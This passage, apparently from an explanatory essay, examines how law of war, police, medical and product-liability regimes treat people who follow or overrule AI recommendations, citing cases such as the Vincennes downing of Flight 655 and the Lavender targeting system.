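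The directive explicitly allows for short decision times. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Systems do not need this approval if they defend a base or a ship with people aboard against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that an operator supervises them and they aim at objects, not people. Patriot and ship defences work this way when they fire automatically at missiles. The exemption removes a slow, careful review because the operator will have little time, but in that review senior officials could examine whether the operator's veto would work. The directive governs weapon systems, and it is doubtful whether software that only proposes targets counts as a weapon system.

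The law of war applies regardless of what software an attacker uses. Under Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar rule protects buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. The United States has not joined the protocol, but in 2023 it added a presumption of civilian status to its law of war manual.

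This presumption legally requires commanders to treat a wrongful attack as worse than a missed enemy. Under the earlier rule for acting, a commander who requires a probability p before firing considers a wrongful attack p ÷ (1 − p) times as bad as a missed enemy. Requiring 60% certainty implies a ratio of 1.5, 90% implies 9 and 99% implies 99. Even odds clearly leave doubt, so the ratio has to be above 1, but the protocol gives no figure. When Britain joined, it declared that the presumption applies only to "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. On that reading, a ship's captain who fears an attack has much more freedom than a planner choosing a target from a list.

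Any such standard applies to each target separately. If a system is wrong about 10% of the time, as Yuval Abraham's sources said of Lavender, its nominations meet a 90% standard on average. But the weakest ones would fall well short, as with the gun camera's alerts. The Vincennes crew reversed the presumption when they labelled the Airbus "unknown, assumed enemy".

Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the time available. A crew with one minute has a lighter duty to check than a staff with a day. But less checking leaves more doubt, and doubt counts in favour of the civilian, so a lack of time does not make it lawful to fire on a guess.

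Few commanders face prosecution for a mistake of this kind, because a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators looking into the strike on the school in Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI behind it. The state may pay even if no individual is at fault. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

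### Whether to follow the machine or overrule it

None of these regimes gives a person a complete defence simply because the machine recommended the action. Most consider what the person could have known at the time. The regimes differ in how they treat someone who follows wrong advice or overrules correct advice.

| Person | Follows wrong advice | Overrules right advice |
|---|---|---|
| US police officer | Usually protected if a reasonable officer would have believed the alert | Seldom liable for failing to protect someone |
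| Doctor | More likely to seem reasonable to mock jurors | Less likely to seem reasonable |
| User of a self-driving car in the UK | Immune while the car is driving itself | Answers as the driver after taking control |
| Commander told that a person is an enemy | Breaks the law of war if too much doubt remained | Breaks no rule that protects civilians by holding fire |

The law of war gives the clearest reason to overrule a machine, but only when the machine's advice is to attack. American law gives police little reason either to follow a machine's advice or to overrule it. The Supreme Court held in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) that a woman had no constitutional right to have the police enforce a restraining order, and in 2023 a Florida jury acquitted the officer who stayed outside during the Parkland school shooting. Orders and the fear of dismissal probably influence officers more than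 liability does.

Doctors have the strongest legal reason to follow the AI's advice. If a doctor expects four times as much liability for overruling right advice as for following wrong advice, then by the earlier rule for acting, she protects herself best by following the advice whenever it is at least 20% likely to be right. If both errors are equally bad for the patient, she should follow it only when it is at least 50% likely to be right. Between 20% and 50%, she is legally safer following advice that she believes is probably wrong. The AI Act will require that she can override the system, but it will not protect her from liability if she overrides it wrongly.

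*Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Nobody can write down their reasons in ten seconds, so when people must decide that fast, the system would have to log what it showed them. Courts would also need the AI's error rates, since mock jurors judged a radiologist differently when they were told those rates.

Makers face a different bias, because the Product Liability Directive gives them a financial reason to set a low alarm threshold, even where false alarms do more harm overall. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. If a gun detector misses a gunman, the maker could owe compensation for every death and injury that a working detector would have prevented, but if it raises a false alarm and police handcuff a pupil without injuring him, the maker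 may owe nothing.
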